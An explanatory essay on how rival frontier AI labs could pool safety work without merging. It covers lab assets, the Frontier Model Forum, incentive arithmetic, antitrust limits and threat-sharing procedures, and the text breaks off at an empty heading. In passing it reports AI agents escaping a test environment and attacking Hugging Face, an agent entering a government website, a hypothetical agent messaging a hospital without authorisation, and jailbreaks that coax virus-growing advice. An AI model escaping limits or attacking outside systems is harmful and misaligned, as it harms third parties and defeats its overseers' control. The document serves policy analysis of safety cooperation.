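# Which frontier AI work rival labs could pool without merging

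## What frontier labs own and how rivals can share work

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Only a handful of firms fit this description. They compete for the same customers but share many problems, such as criminals who misuse their models and models whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict. One response is pooling, in which separate firms contribute to and draw on a common stock of information, tools, research or capacity without changing owners.

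*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Lawmakers wanted a more stable definition and based theirs on the number of operations used in training. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

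### The labs and their rivalry

As of late 2026, the main American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta, which makes the Muse models; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but they matter at least as much as sellers of computing power to others. DeepSeek is probably the Chinese developer best known abroad.

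Frontier labs compete mainly by releasing better models quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the same week of October 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #190*. About a month later Anthropic answered with Claude Fable 5.2, which *AI #194* judged the best choice for the hardest tasks. Large sums are at stake, with Anthropic alone taking in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the rivalry between those two firms, the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly.

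Labs also compete for government business. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some ChatGPT users then left for Claude in protest. Labs discuss common rules partly because a lab that holds back alone can expect another to step in.

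### What a lab owns

A frontier lab owns at least eight different things that are easily lumped together as "the model," and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

Compute is the chips, data centres and power that a lab uses to train and run models. Outsiders can see roughly how much there is, since data centres are hard to hide and firms announce their purchases. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things that make OpenAI, the company Altman runs, look weird. Labs keep private how they divide their capacity between experiments, big training runs and paying customers.

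The data a model learns from consists of text, images and computer code, much of it from the public web, and examples and exercises that the lab pays people to write. Anyone can guess at the public part, but only staff know what the lab bought, commissioned and threw out.

The training recipe is the combination of data, algorithms, settings and order of steps that produces a model. Two labs with similar chips and similar data can produce models of quite different quality, and the recipe accounts for much of the difference. Only a small group of employees knows it, and they carry part of it in their heads, so they can take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Labs used to publish far more of this. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce the amount.

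A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Training starts with an enormous set of numbers that do nothing useful and adjusts them a little at a time until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the finished file and enough chips can run the model without the lab's permission or its filters. Customers never receive the file, but send requests over the internet and get replies. Some developers do publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so with GPT‑2, an early language model, after a period of nervousness that Altman now calls misplaced.

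Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its capabilities, because rivals can train their own models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and labs also do it with their own models, usually to get a smaller and cheaper one. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation on an industrial scale, in breach of the provider's terms, transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. DeepSeek faces accusations of doing this to American models. So a firm that gives a competitor generous access to a model's outputs gives away some of the model's capabilities.

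The remaining assets help labs keep models safe and detect when they are not. Safety methods are the techniques that make a model refuse dangerous requests and behave as its makers intend, plus monitoring of the model in use. They draw on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding which internal activity corresponds to which idea and checking what happens when researchers alter it. Labs publish a fair amount of this work, but they are more careful about the exact safeguards in a live product because a full description would help an attacker get round them.

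Test suites are collections of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. When labs release a model, they usually publish its scores in a document called a system card. They keep many of the questions to themselves because a model trained on the questions will score too well, and because some questions are dangerous in their own right. According to the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit that Meserole directs, its members have begun to sort the results of biological tests by whether to share them with the public, only with trusted experts, or with nobody outside.

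Security controls include rules on who may access the weights, protected hardware, alarms and checks on staff. Outsiders get only general descriptions of these, because details could help attackers. Finally, labs hold records of failures, including jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), cases of misuse, and occasions when a model broke out of its limits during a test. A lab's staff can see all the failures it has noticed, while rivals, regulators and the public see only those it chooses or is legally required to report.

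### Five forms of pooling, and what a merger adds

Rivals can share any of this in at least five ways without a change of ownership. The ways differ mainly in who gets to see the contribution.

- Open publication: a lab puts its work where anyone can read it, competitors and criminals included. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with the system card for its Mythos model, in which it reported that Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill.
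- Bilateral exchange: two labs deal directly with each other, on terms that they settle between themselves. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models.
- A members' clearing house: several firms send information to a common channel, and each can draw on what the others put in. The Forum's members signed an agreement of this sort in March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* records.
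- A jointly funded facility: firms pay into something that none of them owns alone. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot that four labs set up with philanthropists in late 2023, gives grants to outside researchers.
- A neutral third party: an outside body sees what the rivals do not show each other. Many labs have voluntary channels of this kind with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US government, according to Meserole.

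The AI Safety Fund has produced tools such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems that safety teams, regulators and academics can now use. But its first two rounds of grants came to a little over $9 million, and the whole fund is smaller than Anthropic's average revenue over two hours in the third quarter of 2026. The fund is evidence that rivals can pool money, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would do so if the contributions were large enough to be a burden.

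Labs have recently become more open to sharing work through a neutral third party. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that in September 2026 Altman said he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and that labs need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they start. An auditor can examine material that a lab would never send to a competitor. But every lab has to trust the same auditor, and a government office that seems neutral between two American firms will not seem neutral to a Chinese one.

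A merger goes further than any of these. It puts the firms under common ownership, so a gain for one laboratory is a gain for all the shareholders. The firms no longer have to decide item by item which secrets to share, and neither has to worry that the other will release a model first. These are large advantages for safety work, at least in theory, and two leading labs have discussed merging. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the board proposed a merger to Anthropic and offered its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the top job at OpenAI. He declined both, according to Coinspeaker's *AI Firm Anthropic Reportedly Rejects Merger Offer from OpenAI* (2023), which relied on reports by The Information and Reuters. An OpenAI founder has since discussed the talks under oath, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

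The case against merging is that it concentrates power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent such a concentration. The argument suits OpenAI's interest in staying independent, but its merit does not depend on who makes it. A merged lab that made a single release decision would be safer only if it decided well, and no rival would be left to show what a better decision looked like.

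Licences fall somewhere between pooling and merger. Microsoft has for years held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, originally on the condition that they would lapse if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the wording of that condition, concluded that the condition had apparently ended in April 2026. Two firms can evidently share very valuable technology and stay separate, but Microsoft got its rights as an investor, under a contract, which is closer to a sale than to a shared pool.

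### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a standing institution for pooling work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it together on 26 July 2023. Anthropic (2023) described its purpose as ensuring the "safe and responsible development of frontier AI models" through safety research, technical tests and a public library of solutions. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) also listed information sharing among policymakers and industry as an aim. According to the Forum, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Meserole listed the same six members in June 2026.

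The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety, chiefly from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Its board has one executive from each member, most of them from policy or public affairs. It does not lobby or train models. It writes guidance, runs working groups, manages the AI Safety Fund and maintains the members' information channel. Its recent work includes a draft scale for grading jailbreaks by severity, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

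xAI is the most conspicuous absentee among American labs, and no Chinese developer belongs, DeepSeek included. To join, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a track record on safety and that it means to contribute. An absence could therefore reflect a firm's lack of interest as easily as a failure to meet the bar. Whatever the cause, information that moves only through the Forum does not reach a lab that competes directly with all six members. Government channels do somewhat better here: the agreements with the US Commerce Department that Meserole cites, under which officials review models before release, involve xAI along with Google and Microsoft. OpenAI wants broader machinery again, and in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, it called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents.

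### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Five years before the Forum existed, OpenAI committed to a more radical form of help between rivals. In its Charter, which Willison dates to April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

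This promise went well beyond pooling work, because OpenAI would have stopped competing and put its own effort into a rival's project, while remaining a separate organisation. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how close it was to AGI, so OpenAI would presumably have decided whether the clause applied, even though it stood to lose if it did. Forecasts of AGI also vary so widely, even among specialists, that a firm could dispute in good faith for years whether the clause had been triggered.

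It is not entirely clear whether the promise still stands. A stored copy of OpenAI's website still has the Charter with the clause intact, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, appears to count the commitment as kept, along with the rest of the Charter. But the principles that Altman published on 26 April 2026 contain no such clause. They include only a looser expectation of "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts until serious safety problems are sufficiently solved. Desmarais read the change as the end of the promise. That goes a little further than the documents do, since a new text can omit a commitment without withdrawing it. However, Altman pledged in the same text to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, and he did not explain there what had happened to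 this one.

The two texts also assume different futures. The 2018 clause assumes that one project will reach AGI first, and it addresses who should help that project do so safely. In 2026 Altman wants no single company to hold that position, and on that view standing aside for the leader would be a mistake even if the leader were careful. The old clause is therefore an unreliable guide to what OpenAI would do today.

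## Three tests of whether work can be pooled

Labs usually have to decide whether to share a single item, such as a report of an attack or a cheaper way to train models, and rarely face a choice as large as the one in OpenAI's Charter. Whether a lab can pool such an item depends on leakage (what else a rival gains along with it), incentive (whether the contributing lab ends up better off), and competition law, which can prohibit an exchange even when every participant wants it.

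### What leaks

Research on rival countries is useful for thinking about leakage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways joint safety work could backfire, using the United States and China as its main example.

- It could advance capabilities everywhere. Some safety techniques also make models perform better, so a state that wanted those gains for itself would have to share them.
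- It could advance a rival's capabilities in particular. This worries whichever side is ahead, because its partner may learn more from the work than it does.
- It could expose other sensitive information. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know a great deal about those networks.
- It could open a way to do harm. A partner might hide a backdoor, a secret means of entry, in something that both sides use.

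They then rated four areas of work against these risks: verification, protocols, infrastructure, and evaluations. Verification means technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including shared definitions of an incident. Infrastructure covers the software and hardware that researchers work with.

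| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes other sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

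Protocols do best on these tests because writing them mostly means recording what all sides already know. No lab needs access to another's models, and the drafters can leave out topics that touch on national security. The one reservation is that governments and companies have sometimes shaped technical standards to serve their own interests.

Verification does nearly as well. Inspectors can check only the properties that all parties have agreed to reveal, much as countries in the Open Skies Treaty fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution. But an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems, and a partner who helped design a verification tool could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Such flaws are harder to hide if the partners develop the tool in the open and pay anyone who finds a bug.

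Infrastructure gets worse ratings because it is useful for almost anything. A cluster of chips used for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Building on a country's existing systems may also require describing them to a rival. Sharing a system does offer some protection, because each partner can see more of what the other is doing on it.

The main worry about pooling evaluations is elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Sharing these techniques can also help rivals improve their models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, helps testers find its limits but also improves its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of biological or hacking skills also contain a good deal of specialist knowledge.

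Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they do not advise against the other two. The ratings are their own judgements, and the gaps are narrow: verification scores half a step better than evaluations in three columns and the same in the fourth. No area scores above moderate on anything, probably because the list includes only areas where people had already begun to cooperate or had prominently called for cooperation. Model weights and training recipes are not on the list, and they would surely have scored worse.

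The differences within an area also look larger than those between areas. A test of whether a model makes false or biased statements gives away very little, while a test of its hacking skill could give away a lot. So it makes more sense to assess the four risks for a particular test or tool than for evaluations or infrastructure as a whole.

National secrets matter less when the rivals are two companies in the same country, since both answer to one government, which can clear staff at either lab to see dangerous material. Sabotage is also less likely, because a firm that planted a backdoor in a competitor's systems could end up in court. But companies have secrets that hardly come up between governments, such as prices, customer lists and release dates.

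Firms also have more reason to worry about helping a rival. Their customers can easily switch, so even a modest improvement in a competitor's model can quickly cost a lab money. But a formal exchange leaks less new information than it seems to, because departing staff already take some knowledge to rivals.

### Whether a lab gains by contributing

A lab will accept leakage only if it gets enough in return. Suppose a lab has an item that a rival would find useful, and the value of keeping it private is set at zero. Giving it away changes the lab's position in four ways.

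- The rival becomes safer, and the lab gains something from that. Call the gain s.
- The rival may give something back. If p is the chance that it does, and v is the value of what it sends, this is worth p·v on average.
- The rival becomes a stronger competitor, which costs the lab d.
- Staff have to prepare the item, strip out private details and get legal approval. This handling costs k.

The lab contributes if the gains exceed the costs:

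s + p·v − d − k > 0

A lab can benefit when a competitor becomes safer, because a failure at one lab can cause trouble for all of them. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited this incident two months later when he called on the whole industry, including Anthropic, to slow down.

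Here are two cases. All the numbers are invented, and they serve only to show how the rule works.

| Term | Incident data | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| s, gain from a safer rival | 3 | 0 |
| p, chance that the rival reciprocates | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v, value of what comes back | 4 | 10 |
| d, competitive loss | 0.5 | 20 |
| k, handling cost | 0.5 | 1 |
| Result | 5.2 | −16 |

For incident data the sum is 3 + (0.8 × 4) − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.2, so the lab shares it. A report of how an attacker got past a safeguard helps a rival block the same attack but does little to improve the rival's model. For the training recipe the sum is 0 + (0.5 × 10) − 20 − 1 = −16, so the lab keeps it, because the recipe would make the rival's model better without making it any safer.

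Changing p shows how much each case depends on trust. If the lab were certain to get nothing back, incident data would still be worth sharing, at 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. If it were certain to get the rival's recipe in return, it would still lose 11 by sharing its own, so better promises would not make the recipe exchange worthwhile in this example. The exchange would be worthwhile only if d fell below 4, which would require sharing much less of the recipe or sharing it with someone who does not compete.

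Real labs would struggle to estimate these numbers, because the competitive loss depends on what the rival already knows, which the lab cannot see. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying which term prevents pooling than for producing a precise answer.

### Positional value and the leader's problem

The recipe has a high d because much of its worth is positional, meaning it comes only from rivals not having it. Labs gain nothing by swapping purely positional assets. Suppose two equally strong labs each have a secret technique that wins 10 units of business from the other. Each gains 10 from its own technique and loses 10 to its rival's, so neither is ahead, and that stays true if they swap. In the rule, s is 0 and v and d are both 10, so even with certain reciprocity the result is −k, the cost of the paperwork. With a 90% chance of reciprocity it is −1 − k.

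Few assets are valuable only because rivals lack them. A technique that cuts the cost of training saves each lab money even after both have it, so swapping such techniques could benefit both. But competition would probably force the labs to pass much of the saving on to customers. A swap can therefore be good for the public and still do little for the labs that would have to agree to it.

Exchange is also worth less to a leader than to a follower. If the leading lab knows ten useful techniques and the follower knows six, five of which the leader already has, sharing everything leaves both with eleven. The leader gains one technique, the follower gains five, and the leader loses its lead of four. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leading state may refuse to cooperate for this reason. A pool of the two strongest labs could be easier to form than one that includes every lab, but it would leave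 out the labs with the most to learn.

Leaders sometimes give things away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental escalation would have hurt the United States too, so it had reason to share the designs even if the Soviet Union sent nothing back. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In the rule's terms, s was large and d was small, so p could be zero. The closest equivalent in AI is safety methods that a lab can explain without describing its model.

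Ownership ties between the companies make some of them less reluctant to pool work. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on the legal risks of safety cooperation. If a shared technique moved $100 million of profit from Microsoft to OpenAI, Microsoft would in principle recover about $27 million through its stake. That reduces d by about a quarter, but the stake also raises a competition-law concern, because firms that profit from each other's success have less reason to compete.

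### Free riding

The term p covers only what a lab receives because it contributed. In a members' clearing house, every member may get the same alerts whether or not it has sent any. In that case p is zero, and the rule becomes s − d − k.

In another invented example, six labs belong to a pool, and each has one item that would be worth 4 to every other member. A lab that contributes its item loses 1 through a weaker competitive position and the work of handling, and gains only 0.5 from making the others safer. Each lab is therefore 0.5 worse off if it contributes than if it withholds its item. If all six reason this way, the pool stays empty, even though full participation would give each lab five items worth 20 in total and leave it 19.5 ahead.

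The pool could exclude members that do not contribute, so that labs would have to give in order to receive. This remedy is awkward for safety information, because the excluded lab goes on making avoidable mistakes and the others suffer some of the consequences. The alternative is to compel labs to contribute. In his September essay, Amodei preferred regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* attacks this passage, objecting that rules heavy enough to bind everyone would burden newcomers most and so protect Anthropic. The objection is a fair warning about how such rules might turn out, but it does not show that a voluntary pool would work without them.

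Free riding is worst when labs contribute restraint. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The race has four possible outcomes, depending on factors such as the gap between the players and the harm from losing control of the technology. In one, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. Proof that the other side has paused would help here, because it raises p. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Proof doesn't help in that case, because the laggard benefits from the leader's restraint. According to the newspaper, this outcome ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would hurt it more, which corresponds roughly to a larger s.

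### What competition law forbids

Even a pool that benefits every member can be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms that restrain trade. Courts are harshest on bare agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other collaborations under the rule of reason, where a sincere concern for safety does not settle whether a collaboration is legal. AI Central explains that courts consider, among other things, whether the collaboration stays close to its legitimate purpose and whether the firms have shaped it to suit their own competitive interests.

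Exchanging information can be risky even if the labs agree on nothing. Suppose one lab learns that its main rival will not release a new model before March. It can now delay its own release or put off a price cut without fear of losing customers. The rival, expecting this, can take its time as well. Customers then wait longer and pay more. News of a rival's prices or production plans has a similar effect.

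Routing such information through an intermediary does not necessarily help. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the court relied on allegations that each hotel fed current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures into the software and knew that its competitors did the same. The court has not found the hotels liable, but the case suggests that pooling through a neutral third party offers little legal protection if the third party passes on the wrong kind of information. European law is stricter in one respect, since Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that enforcers there can pursue an information exchange without proving a formal agreement.

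Technical information about threats is much safer to share. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal competition law, said that properly designed sharing of threat information, such as attack signatures and defences, carried little antitrust risk. They did not extend this reassurance to prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats the statement as a useful model for reports of AI incidents and model vulnerabilities, but not for discussions of release timing or the pace of development. A lab may slow down its own work whenever it likes, but Holland & Knight warns that if several labs agree to slow down together, opponents can describe the agreement as a limit on output.

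Common safety standards fall in between. Protocols did so well on leakage because writing down good practice reveals little, but they can still run into trouble on competition law. AI Central points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a kind of model also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. A group of labs could set a threshold that suits its members and keeps out a smaller firm.

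### The missing guidelines

American firms used to have general advice on these questions. The DOJ and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000, including "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would normally leave alone. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

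The comment period closed in May 2026. The think tank ICLE proposed a 25% market-share threshold for joint research and development, which two leading labs might together exceed, depending on how one defines the market. On 1 July the agencies were still working on their revision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the DOJ was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Stanley Woodward, then head of its antitrust division, suggested that existing law already had room for safety coordination and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. In mid-November a panel of antitrust experts was still debating whether the agencies needed to issue guidance, so labs appear to have only the statute, past cases and officials' remarks to go on.

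Uncertainty of this kind does some harm by itself. A commentary on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the mere prospect of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating. People familiar with the labs' exchange on distillation told reporters that uncertainty over antitrust guidance was limiting it, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. These sources have an interest in looser rules, so their account is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

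### The dispute over an exemption

The leading labs have given different answers on whether they need a change in the law. In his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, comparing the work to safety cooperation among airlines (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

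Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Lehane meant coordination on safety matters, much of which the 2014 approach would probably cover. Amodei wanted to discuss limits on how fast labs develop their models, which is much closer to an agreement on output. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

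Officials from both parties have shown little support for an exemption. Ferguson, a Trump appointee, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for incumbents to keep challengers out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. AI companies have still sought a broad one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that they had approached both Congress and regulators about protection for a coordinated slowdown.

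Most of the expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), who answered anonymously, also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the DOJ tells a firm in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and picked the panel itself, but its members would presumably benefit from looser rules, which makes the panel's opposition to an exemption a little more persuasive.

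One respondent argued that if a safety agreement reduces competition, a court may not be allowed to excuse it because it makes the public safer. The respondent cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from shoddy work, and lost. This hardly matters for threat reports, which do little harm to competition. It could be decisive for an agreement to slow down, because such an agreement is supposed to work by reducing competition.

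Agency guidance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits either. It covers only what the agencies pursue, though courts may find it persuasive. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI development, citing the essay and rival executives' endorsements of it. According to The Legal 500, the plaintiffs accept that AI may pose safety risks. The case may fail because endorsing an essay is not the same as making an agreement. But a lab's lawyers might still want a statute to protect against such suits, even if the agencies are friendly.

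Holland & Knight says that an existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, helps only in part. It limits the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would go further on a narrow set of subjects. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, it would not cover an agreement on pace. Claims Journal's source said that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Members of Congress were still pressing for additions to the defense bill on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so its final contents were not yet certain.

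## Threat and incident information

Labs already exchange some of the information that the Banks and Schiff bill would protect. Threat information concerns attacks on models and attempts to misuse them, such as a new jailbreak or a network of fake accounts. Incident information concerns events in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, or almost did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a formal channel for such information since March 2025, but the best-known AI incidents of 2026 came to light by other routes. In one case, 84 days passed before anyone told the government whose website an AI agent had entered.

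### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one.

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among labs, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, and those who contribute also expect to learn something.
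- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority about a particular event that meets a set definition. It goes in one direction, usually because a law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an event, repairing the damage and recovering from it.

Responding to an incident, reporting it and sharing its lessons are separate tasks. Suppose an agent under test at one lab sends unauthorised messages to a hospital. Staff respond by shutting the agent down and helping the hospital clean up. The lab reports the incident to a regulator if the law requires it. It also shares what went wrong in its test environment with rival labs so that they can check their own. Reporting does not replace sharing, because a regulator may receive a full report and have no way of passing the lesson on to other labs.

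The Forum wants to keep information sharing between firms separate from reporting to regulators. It argues that firms would tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so automatically obliged them to tell a regulator. It also wants precise definitions for compulsory reports and thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. Slides from a May workshop, published by the US standards agency NIST as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe the Forum as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum represents the companies that would have to file such reports, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising, but its concern that broad duties could lead firms to share less is reasonable.

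### How an exchange works

The Forum describes its procedures only in general terms, but security teams in other industries have exchanged warnings for decades, and their usual sequence is easy to adapt. Suppose lab A finds that a group of accounts is coaxing its model into giving advice on growing a dangerous virus.

1. Lab A detects the problem. Software flags the conversations, and a specialist confirms that the model gave help it should have refused.
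2. Lab A removes private details. It takes out customers' names and personal data, along with anything that would reveal how its model works or what sets off its alarms.
3. Lab A submits what is left. A lawyer checks the report, and the sender marks who may see it.
4. The clearing house distributes the report to named people at the other labs, probably on their security or biosafety teams.
5. The recipients act. Lab B tries the same trick on its own models, fixes whatever fails and searches its records for similar conversations.
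6. Lab B sends feedback. It says whether the trick worked and whether it found any of the same accounts.

Lab A has to share enough detail about the accounts for lab B to recognise the group if it turns up there, but sharing too much may break lab A's promises to customers or privacy law. One compromise is to send scrambled versions of the accounts' email addresses, which lab B can compare with scrambled versions of its own customers' addresses. Lab B then learns of any matches without receiving a readable list of lab A's users.

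Feedback is the easiest step to skip, because by then lab B already has the information it wanted. Replying takes time, and admitting that the trick worked exposes a weakness. But without a reply, lab A cannot tell whether sharing the information helped, and it has less reason to share again.

### The 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025 (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). All of its members signed. The agreement covers three categories of information, and contributors risk giving away something different with each.

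| Category | Examples | What the contributor may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampered training data | Where its safeguards fail |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave | Something about its customers and its monitoring |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make weapons, mount cyberattacks or act on its own | How strong its models are, perhaps before release |

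Information about capabilities of concern is probably the hardest to share. A lab that warns its rivals that its new model is alarmingly good at hacking may give them what they need to prepare, but it also reveals that it has such a model, which is commercially valuable information.

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed categories of purpose, all related to safety or security. For example, they may improve their detection of attacks, repair their own systems, design safety tests, or create artificial training examples that fix a known safety gap in a model. Creating training examples is a sensible use of shared jailbreaks, but a contributor would struggle to enforce the limits because it cannot see what a rival trains on, and teams may disagree about whether a gap is a safety problem or a general weakness.

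Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged briefings on work that its members had already published, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse, and it alerted researchers at the other firms. In February 2026, almost a year after the agreement, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have good or harmful uses. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

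Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the agreement is not public and the Forum has given no figures. They don't know how many warnings members have sent or how quickly, whether all six firms contribute, or whether a firm that sends nothing still receives everything. The pool's exposure to free riding depends on that last point. The Forum could settle most of these doubts without helping attackers by publishing a yearly count of warnings in each category, the typical delay before sending one, and the share that led to a fix.

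The Forum plans to try the exchange with frontier companies outside its membership. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since attackers who find a loophole closed at six labs can try it at a seventh.

### The exchange on distillation

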